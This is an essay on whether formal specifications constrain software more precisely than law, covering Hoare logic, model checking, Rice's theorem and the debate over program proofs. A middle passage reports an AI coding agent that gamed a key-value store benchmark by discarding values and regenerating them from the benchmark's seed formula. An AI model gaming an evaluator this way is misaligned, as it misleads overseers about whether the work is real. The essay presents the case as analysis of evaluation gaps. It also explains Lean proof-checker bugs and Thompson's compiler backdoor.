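# Can Formal Specifications Constrain Software More Precisely than Law?

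## What it means to constrain software by law or by code

A formal specification is a statement of what a computer program must do, written in a language whose grammar and meaning are mathematically defined. Computer scientists use these specifications to find errors in programs and, where possible, to prove that a program has no errors of a certain kind. Law is the older means of controlling what organisations do, with or without computers. It works through legal code, meaning statutes, regulations and similar binding rules written in natural language. Both can apply when a program does something that a statute governs, such as assessing tax, paying a benefit or processing a bank withdrawal. In each case the program follows its instructions, whatever the statute requires, so some people conclude that programming and specification languages, rather than legal texts, are the tools for controlling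 software.

Take the rule that no withdrawal may exceed the balance of the account. As a legal duty it might read: "A bank shall not pay out more than the balance of the customer's account." As a check in the bank's program it takes a few lines:

```
if amount <= balance:
    balance = balance - amount
    pay_out(amount)
else:
    refuse()
```

These lines are source code, the text of a program before it is translated for a machine. The legal duty binds the people who run the bank. If they break it, the money has already gone by the time there is a complaint, an audit or perhaps a fine. The source code determines whether the cash machine pays or refuses, without placing a duty on anyone. A customer who asks for too much gets nothing, and no court is involved. If a programmer types `<` where `<=` belongs, the machine refuses every customer who tries to empty their account. A judgment against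 the bank doesn't change that until somebody edits the code.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The example supports the weak claim that code is the immediate cause of what software does, because a processor executes instructions, not statutes. This is hard to dispute. The strong claim is that people must therefore control software through programming and specification languages.

The "therefore" needs its own argument. A bank teller's hand is the immediate cause of notes leaving the till, but that does not mean the law must regulate hands. Still, the strong claim has some support, because a program, unlike a teller, cannot read the statute and hesitate. The statute affects a program only after someone has translated the rule into code, and a mistake in the translation then recurs at every cash machine the bank owns.

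Legal scholars developed the weak claim in the late 1990s. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that technical standards, system configurations and even default settings impose rules on network users, alongside the rules made by government. He named this body of rules "Lex Informatica" and urged policymakers to understand and encourage it. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, listed law, social norms, markets and code as four constraints on behaviour. In his account, law works through commands backed by the threat of later punishment, while code makes some behaviour possible and other behaviour impossible. His example is children's access to pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but requests to a website look the same whoever sends them, so a ban on sales to minors that works in a shop is hard to enforce online.

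Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* made the slogan "code is law" famous, but it argues that governments can shape the code. Cyberspace has no fixed nature, and a government can push its code towards a different design, such as one that lets users certify their age. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig (2000) added that people write the code, and asked whether the public has a part in their choices. He pointed to RealJukebox, a music program that secretly reported to its maker what it found on users' hard disks. Lessig granted that a better technical design might have prevented this, but he thought that a law making such data the user's property would also work well. Such a law would influence software through its makers' incentives.

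Reidenberg and Lessig asked how software constrains people, whereas the strong claim is about how people constrain software. The slogan obscures this difference. One can accept everything the two scholars said about code as a regulator and still think that fines are the best way to regulate software.

Grimmelmann's *Regulation by Software* (2005) gives the closest analysis of what is distinctive about code. Lessig had treated software as a kind of architecture, like a speed bump. Grimmelmann agreed that both work without further human intervention and prevent the forbidden act, whereas law punishes it afterward. But he argued that software is also plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any system they can imagine and describe precisely, which makes it more like law than physical architecture. He noted that people subject to a program may have no way to find out what it permits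 and forbids, and that they cannot ignore its decisions as parties to a contract often ignore a legal default rule. Programs also fail suddenly, sometimes because of a single wrong bit, with no person involved to notice that the result is absurd. Grimmelmann expected software to work well for running auction sites and stock exchanges, where the rules are simple and well understood, but he saw several pitfalls in using it to stop people copying music and films.

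### Three things that precision can mean

Grimmelmann wrote that rules in software are "free from ambiguity, discretion, and subversion". These properties are easier to assess separately. Someone who says that a formal rule constrains more precisely than a legal one may mean any of the following.

- **Single meaning.** The text yields one answer for every case. The check in the bank's program does so, since for any two numbers the amount either exceeds the balance or does not. The statute leaves questions. Does the balance include a cheque that has not cleared, or an agreed overdraft?
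- **No discretion.** Whoever or whatever applies the rule cannot choose to depart from it.
- **Fit to intent.** The rule requires what the people responsible for it wanted, including in cases they did not think about.

A formula in a paper contract can have a single meaning even if a clerk ignores it. Conversely, computers can apply rules without discretion when the rules are written in a language that has no formal semantics, a mathematical account of what each expression means. The French tax authority computes what taxpayers owe with a program in M, a language it has used since the 1990s. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes how researchers reverse-engineered M and gave it a formal semantics. By then, computers had been applying the tax program for decades.

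Fit to intent is the property most people ultimately care about, and the other two do not guarantee it. The program with the mistyped `<` has a single meaning and leaves no discretion to anyone, but it is wrong. A branch manager who lets a customer overdraw by two euros to pay for a taxi to hospital breaks the rule but may be doing exactly what the bank would want. Discretion can make up for a badly drafted rule, but people like rules that leave none because it can also undermine a good one.

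A mathematical proof can show that a program obeys its specification in every case the proof covers, but it cannot show that the specification was what anyone wanted. A trial in which people write formal rules and others check them against the original purpose can provide evidence about that. Grimmelmann limits the reach of formal languages to areas of law that use rules rather than standards ("55 miles an hour" rather than "a reasonable speed"), whose participants prize clarity, and whose structures recur. In those areas, someone has already done much of the work of deciding what the rule should be.

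### From intent to behaviour

Several texts lie between what a bank wants and what a cash machine does, each a translation of an earlier one. Few projects write all of them, and most go straight from informal requirements to source code. The full chain for the withdrawal rule would look like this.

| Stage | The withdrawal rule at this stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Customers can get at their own money and at nobody else's | Nobody has written it down in full |
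| Legal text | "A bank shall not pay out more than the balance" | The word "balance" leaves cases open |
| Requirements | The machine refuses requests above the available balance and pays all others promptly | The authors omit what seems obvious to them |
| Formal specification | For every balance *b* and amount *a* > 0: if *a* ≤ *b*, pay *a* and set the balance to *b* − *a*; otherwise pay nothing and keep *b* | The formula covers only part of the requirements; here "promptly" has dropped out |
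| Source code | The lines of program above | A programmer types `<` for `<=` |
| Compiled program | The machine instructions that a translating program, the compiler, produces | The compiler contains an error |
| Behaviour in the world | Notes leave the machine, or they do not | Two machines serve one account in the same second |

A specification, formal or not, states what a program must do without necessarily stating how. The formula in the table leaves open whether the bank keeps its balances in a file or a database. It also requires more than the statute does. A cash machine that refused every request would obey "no withdrawal may exceed the balance". It would violate the formula, but only because the formula's author thought to add a requirement that the program pay whenever the balance covers the withdrawal.

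Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification, usually with a computer checking each step. The proof typically covers the source code, and in some projects it also covers the compiled program. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold for the running system: the proof checker, the compiler (unless the proof extends to its output), the hardware and the stated assumptions.

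The last row of the table shows how an assumption can do damage. An account holds 100 euros, and its owner and an accomplice each request 80 at the same time from different machines. Both machines read a balance of 100, approve the request, pay out 80, and record a new balance of 20. The two people receive 160 euros in total. Each machine followed its programmed rule, but the formula describes a single withdrawal, and whoever relied on it assumed that withdrawals happen one at a time.

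### Three gaps, and a store that kept no values

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give these failures a common vocabulary. A developer, human or AI, revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it. The evaluator may be a set of tests, a reviewer or a proof checker. It judges *P* against the recorded requirements *R*, under a model *M* of the environment in which the program will run:

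*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

This formula leaves out the intent *I* of the people responsible, which *R* records only in part, and the real world *W*, which *M* simplifies. The requirement gap is the difference between *I* and *R*, and the model gap is the difference between *M* and *W*. The evaluation gap lies inside the formula and occurs when *E* accepts *P* although *P* violates *R* in some case that *M* allows. At the bank, a machine that refuses everyone exposes a requirement gap, and the couple with 160 euros exploit a model gap. The mistyped `<` exposes an evaluation gap if it gets through because no tester tried to withdraw the exact balance.

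Their main example comes from an experiment by an overlapping group at Berkeley. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build key-value stores, which are simple databases that file a value under a key and return it on request. The agents worked from a specification on three "cards", for requirements, environment and workload, and tried to make the store as fast as possible. Liu and colleagues chose key-value stores partly because correctness seemed easy to check, since a read must return the last value written under that key. They thought this left an agent no room for fake improvements.

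After about twelve rounds without progress in one run, measured throughput, the number of operations per second, rose sixfold, and the program passed its tests. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark produced its test values by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed, so the agent's program discarded the values, kept a 16-byte seed for each key, and recomputed the value whenever a test read that key. In the sample specification that Liu and colleagues print, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would fill 25 gigabytes, exceeding the memory budget of 8 gigabytes, while seeds for the same number of keys would fill only 4 gigabytes.

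Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps in this case. The first is a requirement gap, because nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. They admit that writing this had not occurred to them. The second is a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable while real clients' values are not. On their account, neither fix would close the other gap, so the requirement must be added and the test data must also be made realistic.

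The problem may not be a gap in the requirement. The sample requirement card already calls for a read to return the last value written. If that covers every possible value, the seed trick violates it, since there are 2<sup>800</sup> possible 100-byte values and only 2<sup>128</sup> possible 16-byte seeds. The requirement would then be sound, and the fault would lie in the tests or the assumed inputs. If the requirement covers only the values the benchmark produces, the trick is legitimate. A formal specification would have to remove this ambiguity in the English, because "for every value *v*" needs a stated range for *v*. But if the specification restricted that range to the benchmark's own values, a valid proof could still show that the seed-keeping store is correct.

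A smaller episode from the same experiment shows a requirement gap more clearly. The researchers specified an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable store the agent produced used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. The specification did not mention headroom; its author had assumed that any sensible engineer would leave some. Once the researchers added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent free.

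Formal verification addresses the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that, for fixed *R* and *M*, a sound proof closes this gap completely, provided that the trusted base is correct. They hold that nobody can in general certify that the other two gaps are closed for a system in an open and changing world, though they allow exceptions where both intent and world have firm bounds. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output the sum of two numbers modulo 256, has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so a specification can state the desired output for all of them. The guarantee still covers only the arithmetic, and covering the circuit's speed or heat would require extending both the requirements and the model.

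## How a formal specification constrains a program

A formal language has a syntax and a semantics. The syntax is a set of rules about which strings of symbols belong to the language, so a machine can reject `amount <= <= balance` without any knowledge of banking. The semantics assigns a mathematical meaning to every string in the language. *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Grimmelmann, 2023) gives a typical semantic rule: if the expression *e*<sub>1</sub> has the value *v*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> has the value *v*<sub>2</sub>, then `add` *e*<sub>1</sub> *e*<sub>2</sub> has the value *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>. Applying such rules repeatedly gives the value of a longer expression without anyone exercising judgement.

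English grammar offers no such guarantee. Suppose a bank's terms read: "The bank may refuse withdrawals by minors and visitors without identification." A sixteen-year-old arrives with a passport. Whether the bank may refuse her depends on whether "without identification" applies to minors or only to visitors, and the grammar permits both readings. The author of a formula has to write one of these:

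- (minor *or* visitor) *and* no identification
- minor *or* (visitor *and* no identification)

The author has to choose where the brackets go when writing the formula, whereas a court may have to choose how to read the English sentence years later. Neither formula settles whether a library card counts as identification. Both treat "no identification" as a condition that is either true or false, so someone has to decide separately whether it is true.

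A formula also has a single meaning only within a chosen mathematical framework. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) presents almost the same short program in two programming languages, OCaml and Haskell, to compute the factorial of a number *n* (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*). For *n* = 30, the Haskell program returned the correct 33-digit number and the OCaml program returned 458,793,068,007,522,304. Each program ran correctly by its own language's arithmetic. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size, so a result that doesn't fit wraps round like a car's odometer, whereas the Haskell program's integers grew to fit the result.

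*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) distinguishes three ways a machine can handle a sum too large for it to represent. If an account already holds the maximum balance and a customer deposits one more cent, then under strict interpretation the sum does not exist and the program never completes the operation. Under the "firm boundary" rule, the balance stays at the maximum. Under modulo arithmetic, it becomes zero. Hoare's nine basic axioms for addition and multiplication are compatible with all three, so a proof about large balances needs an extra axiom specifying one of them, and the proof then holds only on machines that satisfy that axiom.

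### Hoare's notation and the withdrawal

In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he turned to axioms because the programming language he had worked with had a rigorously formal grammar but an informal semantics, even though the semantics mattered more. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) credits articles by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Hoare (1969) with starting the study of program logics.

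Hoare wrote *P* {*Q*} *R* to mean that if the statement *P* is true before the program *Q* starts, then the statement *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. *P* is the precondition and *R* the postcondition. For the bank's withdrawal program, with *b* and *a* as names for the starting balance and the requested amount, they could be:

- ***P*:** balance = *b*, amount = *a*, *a* > 0, and paid = 0.
- ***Q*:** the lines that compare the amount with the balance, then pay or refuse.
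- ***R*:** if *a* ≤ *b*, then balance = *b* − *a* and paid = *a*; otherwise balance = *b* and paid = 0.

The proof works backwards from *R*, using Hoare's axiom for assignment. For a statement to be true after the program assigns an expression to a variable, it must have been true beforehand with that expression in place of the variable. When *a* ≤ *b*, the final balance must equal *b* − *a*, so "balance − amount = *b* − *a*" must be true before the subtraction. This follows from *P*. When *a* > *b*, the program changes nothing, as *R* requires. These are the only two cases, so this short proof covers every balance and every positive amount.

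With the mistyped `<` back in place, the program refuses a customer who asks for exactly the balance. In that case paid is 0, but *R* requires paid = *a*, and *a* is greater than 0, so the proof fails. It would have succeeded with a weaker postcondition, such as "the balance is never negative".

The precondition matters as much. If *a* is −50, the amount is no greater than the balance, and the program "withdraws" −50 by adding 50 to the account. The proof does not cover this case because *P* excludes negative amounts, so someone must still make sure that no keypad or other program can send one. In a reply printed with Grimmelmann's essay, Marieke Huisman, a professor of software reliability at the University of Twente, calls the precondition and postcondition together a "program contract", in which the precondition states which inputs are legal and the postcondition states what the program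 guarantees for them.

### Sorting 3, 1, 2

A specification can leave out most of what its author wanted without looking incomplete. For example, a program that should sort a list of numbers might have the specification "the output is in ascending order". Formally, for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the item at *i* is no greater than the item at *j*. Given 3, 1, 2, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 meets this specification. So does a program that returns an empty list, which has no two positions and so cannot violate the formula, and a program that always returns 7, 7, 7.

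The usual fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring equally often in both. This rules out the empty list and the list of sevens, and leaves 1, 2, 3 as the only correct output for the input 3, 1, 2.

The fuller specification still sets no limit on running time. A program can meet it by trying every possible order of the items until it finds an ascending one. The number of orders grows from six for three items to about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> for twenty, which could take a computer 77 years at a billion orders a second.

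The specification also leaves open the order of equal items. This makes no difference for plain numbers, since two copies of 50 are interchangeable, but it can matter for records such as bank withdrawals. If a clerk sorts a chronological list of withdrawals by amount, the specification allows a 50-euro withdrawal made at ten o'clock to come before one made at nine. To prevent this, the specification's author must add that equal items keep their original order.

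Proof is useful even for a task as familiar as sorting. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug that the team behind the verification tool KeY found in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java.

### Proof, and what the proof checker leaves out

The withdrawal program has only two paths. A program with a loop may have infinitely many, because the loop can run any number of times. The proof therefore needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* through repeated subtraction. It starts with the remainder *r* = *x* and the quotient *q* = 0. As long as *y* ≤ *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. The invariant is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. For 7 divided by 2, the pair (*r*, *q*) takes the values (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and *r* + 2*q* is 7 every time. When the loop stops, the invariant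 still holds and *r* is smaller than *y*, so *q* and *r* are the quotient and remainder. The proof doesn't depend on particular values of *x* and *y*, so it covers all of them.

Hoare's theorem has no precondition that *y* be positive, so it also covers division by zero. If *y* is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever and never finishes. The theorem is still true, because *P* {*Q*} *R* guarantees a result only if the program terminates. Hoare pointed out this limit of his rules. Proving that a program terminates takes a separate argument, such as showing that some whole number decreases with every pass through the loop and cannot fall below zero.

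Long proofs contain mistakes of their own, so people often write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle that checks every step. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proof may come from a student, a search program or an AI model, and the kernel checks only whether its steps establish the stated theorem.

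The kernel is part of the trusted base, and kernels have bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean fixed two that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. Patrick Hulin discovered one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026. It did not affect the procedure that Lean recommends for suspicious proofs, in which a tool called comparator builds the proof in isolation and then replays it in the kernel, an independent checker or both. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 reported a second bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both at once.

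These attacks need an author who sets out to deceive, so they matter little to a programmer checking their own work, but they would matter to a regulator who accepted proofs from the firms it supervised. The developers' remedy is to use more checkers. Lean (2026) lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, since a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that would go unnoticed if only one were used.

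A compiled program depends on more than the kernel. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, but the project's other proofs cover the compression method. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes having an AI agent attack a copy of the program with the theorems removed. The agent ran it more than 105 million times on distorted inputs.

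It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a strong result because this kind of software has a long record of them. It found two bugs elsewhere. A part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs, crashed on a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. Every proof about lean-zip had assumed that this code worked. To reserve memory for *n* bytes, the runtime computed 24 + *n*. For *n* near the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to about 23, as in Hoare's modulo arithmetic, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold.

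### Model checking

A model checker works on a model, which is a simplified description of a system as a set of states and the steps between them. It visits every state that the system can reach and tests a property in each, without needing the user to supply an invariant.

The two cash machines that each paid 80 euros from the same account holding 100 can be modelled as taking two steps each. A machine first reads and checks the balance, then pays and writes the new balance. Because each machine reads before it pays, the four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them, one machine finishes before the other starts, and the second customer gets nothing. In the other four, both machines read the balance before either writes, and both pay. A model checker given the property "the total paid never exceeds 100" would report one of these four orders, step by step, as a counterexample.

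People are bad at listing such orders. Huisman gives the example of a variable *x* that starts at 0. One computation adds 4 to it and another multiplies it by 4. She names two possible results, 16 if the addition goes first and 4 if the multiplication does. These assume that each computation runs without interruption. If both read *x* before either stores its answer, and the multiplication stores last, the result is 0. Huisman also explains that running the program may not reveal every outcome, because the same computation may always go first on one computer, with the other results appearing only after a move to different hardware.

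Properties about the order of events need a logic with time in it. In linear temporal logic, **G** means "at every moment from now on" and **F** means "now or at some later moment". The requirement that every request is eventually answered becomes:

**G** (request → **F** answer)

No finite test can refute this formula, because an answer could still come after the test ends. In a model with finitely many states, however, a model checker can look for a counterexample in the form of a loop that the system could repeat forever without answering.

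Suppose the bank repairs the double payment by making each machine lock the account before it reads the balance. The total paid then never exceeds 100. But if the model allows a machine to lose power while it holds the lock, the other customer waits forever, and the temporal formula fails. The formula is also weaker than it may look, because an answer after ten years satisfies it, and so does refusing every request. If two requests arrive before any answer, a single answer satisfies it for both.

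The work required for an exhaustive search grows with the number of states. If each machine can be in three states, twenty machines have about 3.5 billion combinations, not counting the possible balances. Engineers therefore shrink the model, say to three machines and balances from 0 to 5, or use methods that treat many states at once. To extend a result from a small model to a larger system, they need a further argument that the two behave alike.

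### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute. The result, known as Rice's theorem, covers any such property that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of how a program's text looks. A regulator therefore cannot have a program that reads any other program and always reports correctly whether it obeys a rule about such a property.

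No checker can always determine whether a program ever pays out more than the balance. For any program *X*, disabling its own payments and adding a final line that pays a million euros from an empty account produces a program that overpays exactly when *X* finishes. A checker that always gave the right answer about overpayment could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 no program can do.

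The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a checker that is always right and always answers. A useful tool may answer "don't know", or reject some correct programs so that it never accepts a wrong one. People can also still prove properties of a particular program. The withdrawal program has no loop, so checking its two paths is enough. Programmers writing larger programs can avoid constructions that are hard to reason about and supply an invariant for each loop. A machine can check a finished proof even when no machine could be sure of finding one.

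An authority cannot count on being able to analyse whatever code a firm submits. It can instead put the burden of proof on the firm by requiring each program to come with a proof that it meets the formal specification, and refusing programs that lack one.

### Does source code fix behaviour?

Hoare opened his 1969 article by calling programming "an exact science" because all the consequences of running a program in a given environment follow, in principle, from its text. The claim that software must be controlled through code depends on a similar assumption. But even for a program as short as the withdrawal check, those consequences depend heavily on the environment.

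The compiler is part of it. Suppose a programmer working in the language C wants to stop deposits that would make a balance too large for the machine:

```
if (balance + deposit < balance)
    refuse();
```

The programmer expects an oversized sum to wrap round to a negative number, which the test would catch. But the C standard classes overflow of ordinary signed integers as "undefined behaviour" and places no requirement on what a program does once it happens. A compiler may therefore translate the test as `deposit < 0`, which is equivalent whenever no overflow occurs. The compiled program then lacks the overflow check the programmer wrote, even though the compiler has followed the standard.

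Configuration and data can change a program's behaviour without changing the program itself. Bernardi and colleagues count configuration files as part of software, although most verification deals with programs alone. If the bank's program reads customers' overdraft limits from a file, an employee who edits the file changes what every machine pays out. A web browser even runs instructions that arrive with the pages it loads.

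Hardware can also fail. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and Grimmelmann also mentions power surges and rats that chew through wires. Hoare wrote that a proof holds only if the implementation of the language conforms to its axioms. He hoped that people would one day prove compilers and circuits correct too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how far behaviour can depart from source code when someone intends it to. Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described an attack on its C compiler, which is itself written in C:

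1. He changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a password he knows.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this altered source once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

The source of the compiler and the login program now shows nothing wrong, but anyone who recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets one that inserts both changes again. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects a user from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more. He added that he could have attacked an assembler or a processor's microcode instead, where the change would be even harder to detect.

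A proof about the login program's source would remain valid but would not keep Thompson out. Proofs that extend to the compiler or the machine code, as with the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, leave an attacker fewer places to hide a backdoor, but the program that checks those proofs was itself compiled. An authority that controls only the source text therefore does not fully control what the machine does.

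### Meaning by agreement

Even on a faultless machine, something has to determine what the source code means. For Python, it is the agreement among the people who use the language on what counts as Python. Grimmelmann's example is the expression `2 ** 3`. Its meaning may not seem to depend on what programmers think, since a novice who has never seen `**` can type it and will get 8. But Grimmelmann could alter his own copy of Python so that `**` multiplies, and it would print 6. His copy would be wrong because it departs from what Python's users have agreed on.

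He describes four ways communities record such agreements: descriptions in ordinary language (Java's reference manual has 848 pages), formal semantics, test cases, and a reference implementation, which is a particular program whose behaviour everyone treats as correct. These records can conflict, and communities revise them. For example, Python 3.5.2 rejects the number `1_000_000`, while Python 3.6.1 reads it as a million.

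Grimmelmann distinguishes three meanings of a program. Its naive functional meaning is whatever happens when it runs on a specific computer. Its literal functional meaning is what would happen on a computer that correctly implements the language. Its ordinary functional meaning is what reasonable people in the programmer's position would expect it to do if it had no bugs. Suppose a cash machine pays 1,000 dollars to anyone who holds down six particular buttons. If the fault is in the bank's source code, the payment agrees with the naive and literal meanings, so the bank can call it a mistake only by appealing to the ordinary meaning.

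Courts have had to choose between these meanings. Robert Morris spread a self-copying program through thousands of computers by exploiting holes in existing software, including the mail program sendmail. Sendmail's literal meaning permitted this, but the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 looked at the program's intended function and held that he had acted without authorisation. Grimmelmann thinks the literal meaning should prevail in other cases. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list directories that search engines should not index. If the site's owner types "Dsallow" for "Disallow", he argues, search engines are allowed to index those directories, because their operators can't be expected to foresee every misspelling.

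Huisman objects that computer science already has a well-defined concept of a program's meaning, its formal semantics, which normally prevails if other descriptions disagree with it. This answers much of the worry about ambiguity for languages that have an accepted formal semantics. But people still have to agree to accept that semantics as the definition of their language, and as Grimmelmann notes, a formal semantics can contain mistakes.

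But his argument shows less than the word "social" may suggest. The rules of chess are also a convention, but two players who accept them cannot reasonably disagree about whether a position is checkmate. Similarly, once a community has fixed a language and its version, the result of `2 ** 3` is settled. With formal languages, people mostly disagree about which definitions to choose, whereas a legal word such as "reasonable" can cause a new dispute in every case.

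Ordinary functional meaning depends on what people would have expected, so it has no such fixed point. Huisman proposes fixing it in advance by treating the program's contract as the program's intended meaning, on which users may rely. Grimmelmann agrees that such a contract will often be the best evidence a court can get. With the withdrawal formula on file, the bank could show that the six-button payment was an error whenever it exceeded the balance. If the customer had 5,000 dollars in the account and the machine deducted the 1,000 correctly, the formula would not help, because it does not specify which buttons count as a request.

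## Arguments about whether a specification can capture intent

Huisman's proposal to treat a program's contract as its intended meaning works only if the contract matches what people intended. Decades earlier, critics of program proofs had questioned whether the two match. Much of the dispute took place between 1979 and 1989 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

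### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues at a blackboard, and referees read it. Others restate it in their own terms and use it in further proofs. This process exposes errors, but it can be slow. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In another case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. The Japanese group re-examined its own proof only after a third group had confirmed the American result.

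De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs never go through this process. The proof of even a small program can run to dozens of pages of simple substitutions, and nobody will sketch that for a friend. People must therefore accept it on faith or not at all. They also saw no reason to think that proofs of small parts would add up to a proof of a large system, or that a proof would still hold after a single line changed. They believed that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough for a real task, and pointed out that nobody had verified a program that prints real cheques.

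The magazine printed eleven letters in reply, under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Most praised the article, but the computer scientists Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer defended verification. Lamport argued that whether a theorem follows from the axioms doesn't depend on what the community thinks, and that a program its author has only tested is like a conjecture. Maurer compared a program verifier to a compiler, which programmers trust without reading the machine code it produces. He added that changing one subroutine doesn't invalidate the proofs of the others. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about 10,000 dollars, but admitted that this wasn't worth the money. De Millo and colleagues replied that the only evidence for the value of imperfect proofs was the testimony of the people who produced them.

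Proof assistants have since resolved the objection about reading, because people who trust the proof-checking kernel need to read only the theorem and its definitions. That trust still depends partly on a social process in which people look for bugs in the kernel, as they have with Lean's.

The claim that such proofs are impossible for real systems was wrong. Krentsel and colleagues cite two examples, the seL4 operating-system kernel and IronFleet, a project on distributed systems. But *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) observes that verification has mostly stayed with low-level properties and with infrastructure such as file systems and compilers, and that extending a proof even part of the way to the behaviour users see takes "heroic efforts". The cheque printer of 1979 would need this harder kind of proof.

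Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the 1979 article for an anthology of classic papers, a colleague of Lewis's accused it of "polemical overreach". The charge fits the claim of impossibility, but it applies less well to an argument that takes up only a few paragraphs of the article and doesn't depend on how good the tools are.

### The specification as a second program

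People's requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident. They added that a proof that a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if the two have independent origins. Suppose a programmer discovers that the cash machine refuses customers who ask for their exact balance, and changes the specification to match the program by writing `<` there too. The proof would then succeed even though customers still couldn't withdraw their full balance.

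Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, went further in his letter, arguing that a machine-readable specification is itself a program and that people make the same kinds of mistakes when writing one. A verifier can therefore show only that the specification and the program agree, and both may fail to capture the intended purpose. De Millo and colleagues responded by asking why anyone should write the program at all if writing specifications is less error-prone than programming.

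The intent of a sorting program is easy to specify. The specification "an ascending rearrangement of the input" fits on one line, where a mistake is easy to see, but it gives no fast way to sort, so somebody still has to write the program. But the payroll of the French national railway, an example from the 1979 article, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill. A specification has to list those rates just as the program does, and a wrong rate is as easy to write in one as in the other. Two people who encode the rates separately will catch many of each other's slips, but not a misreading that they share. Tax and benefit rules are more like the payroll than like sorting, so proving that their software meets its specification removes fewer of the likely mistakes than it does for sorting.

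Maurer distinguished program correctness, whether a program satisfies its specification, from specification correctness, whether the specification is what the users wanted. He accepted that only the first can be proved. He expected the remaining bugs in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule, in which staff follow every regulation to the letter. For example, a program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it.

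Richard Hill, another correspondent, concluded that avoiding wrong specifications was more urgent than proving programs. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 40 per cent went on enhancements for users and only 17 per cent on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The figures support him only in part, because users also ask for enhancements when their needs have changed, which doesn't mean the original specification was wrong.

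### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals.

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, with this incident. He argued that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Programs act on the world but work with a model of it, and every model leaves things out on purpose. Some traffic lights, for instance, detect vehicles by their metal, so a cyclist may wait in vain for a green light. Mathematical logic has a theory of how a program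 relates to its model, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

The software engineer Michael Jackson turned this division into a working method. As Meng and colleagues explain it, a specification in his sense describes behaviour at the interface between the machine and the world, while a requirement describes the intended effect in the world. Facts about the world have to bridge the distance. If *D* stands for those facts, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement, the engineer must show that

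*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

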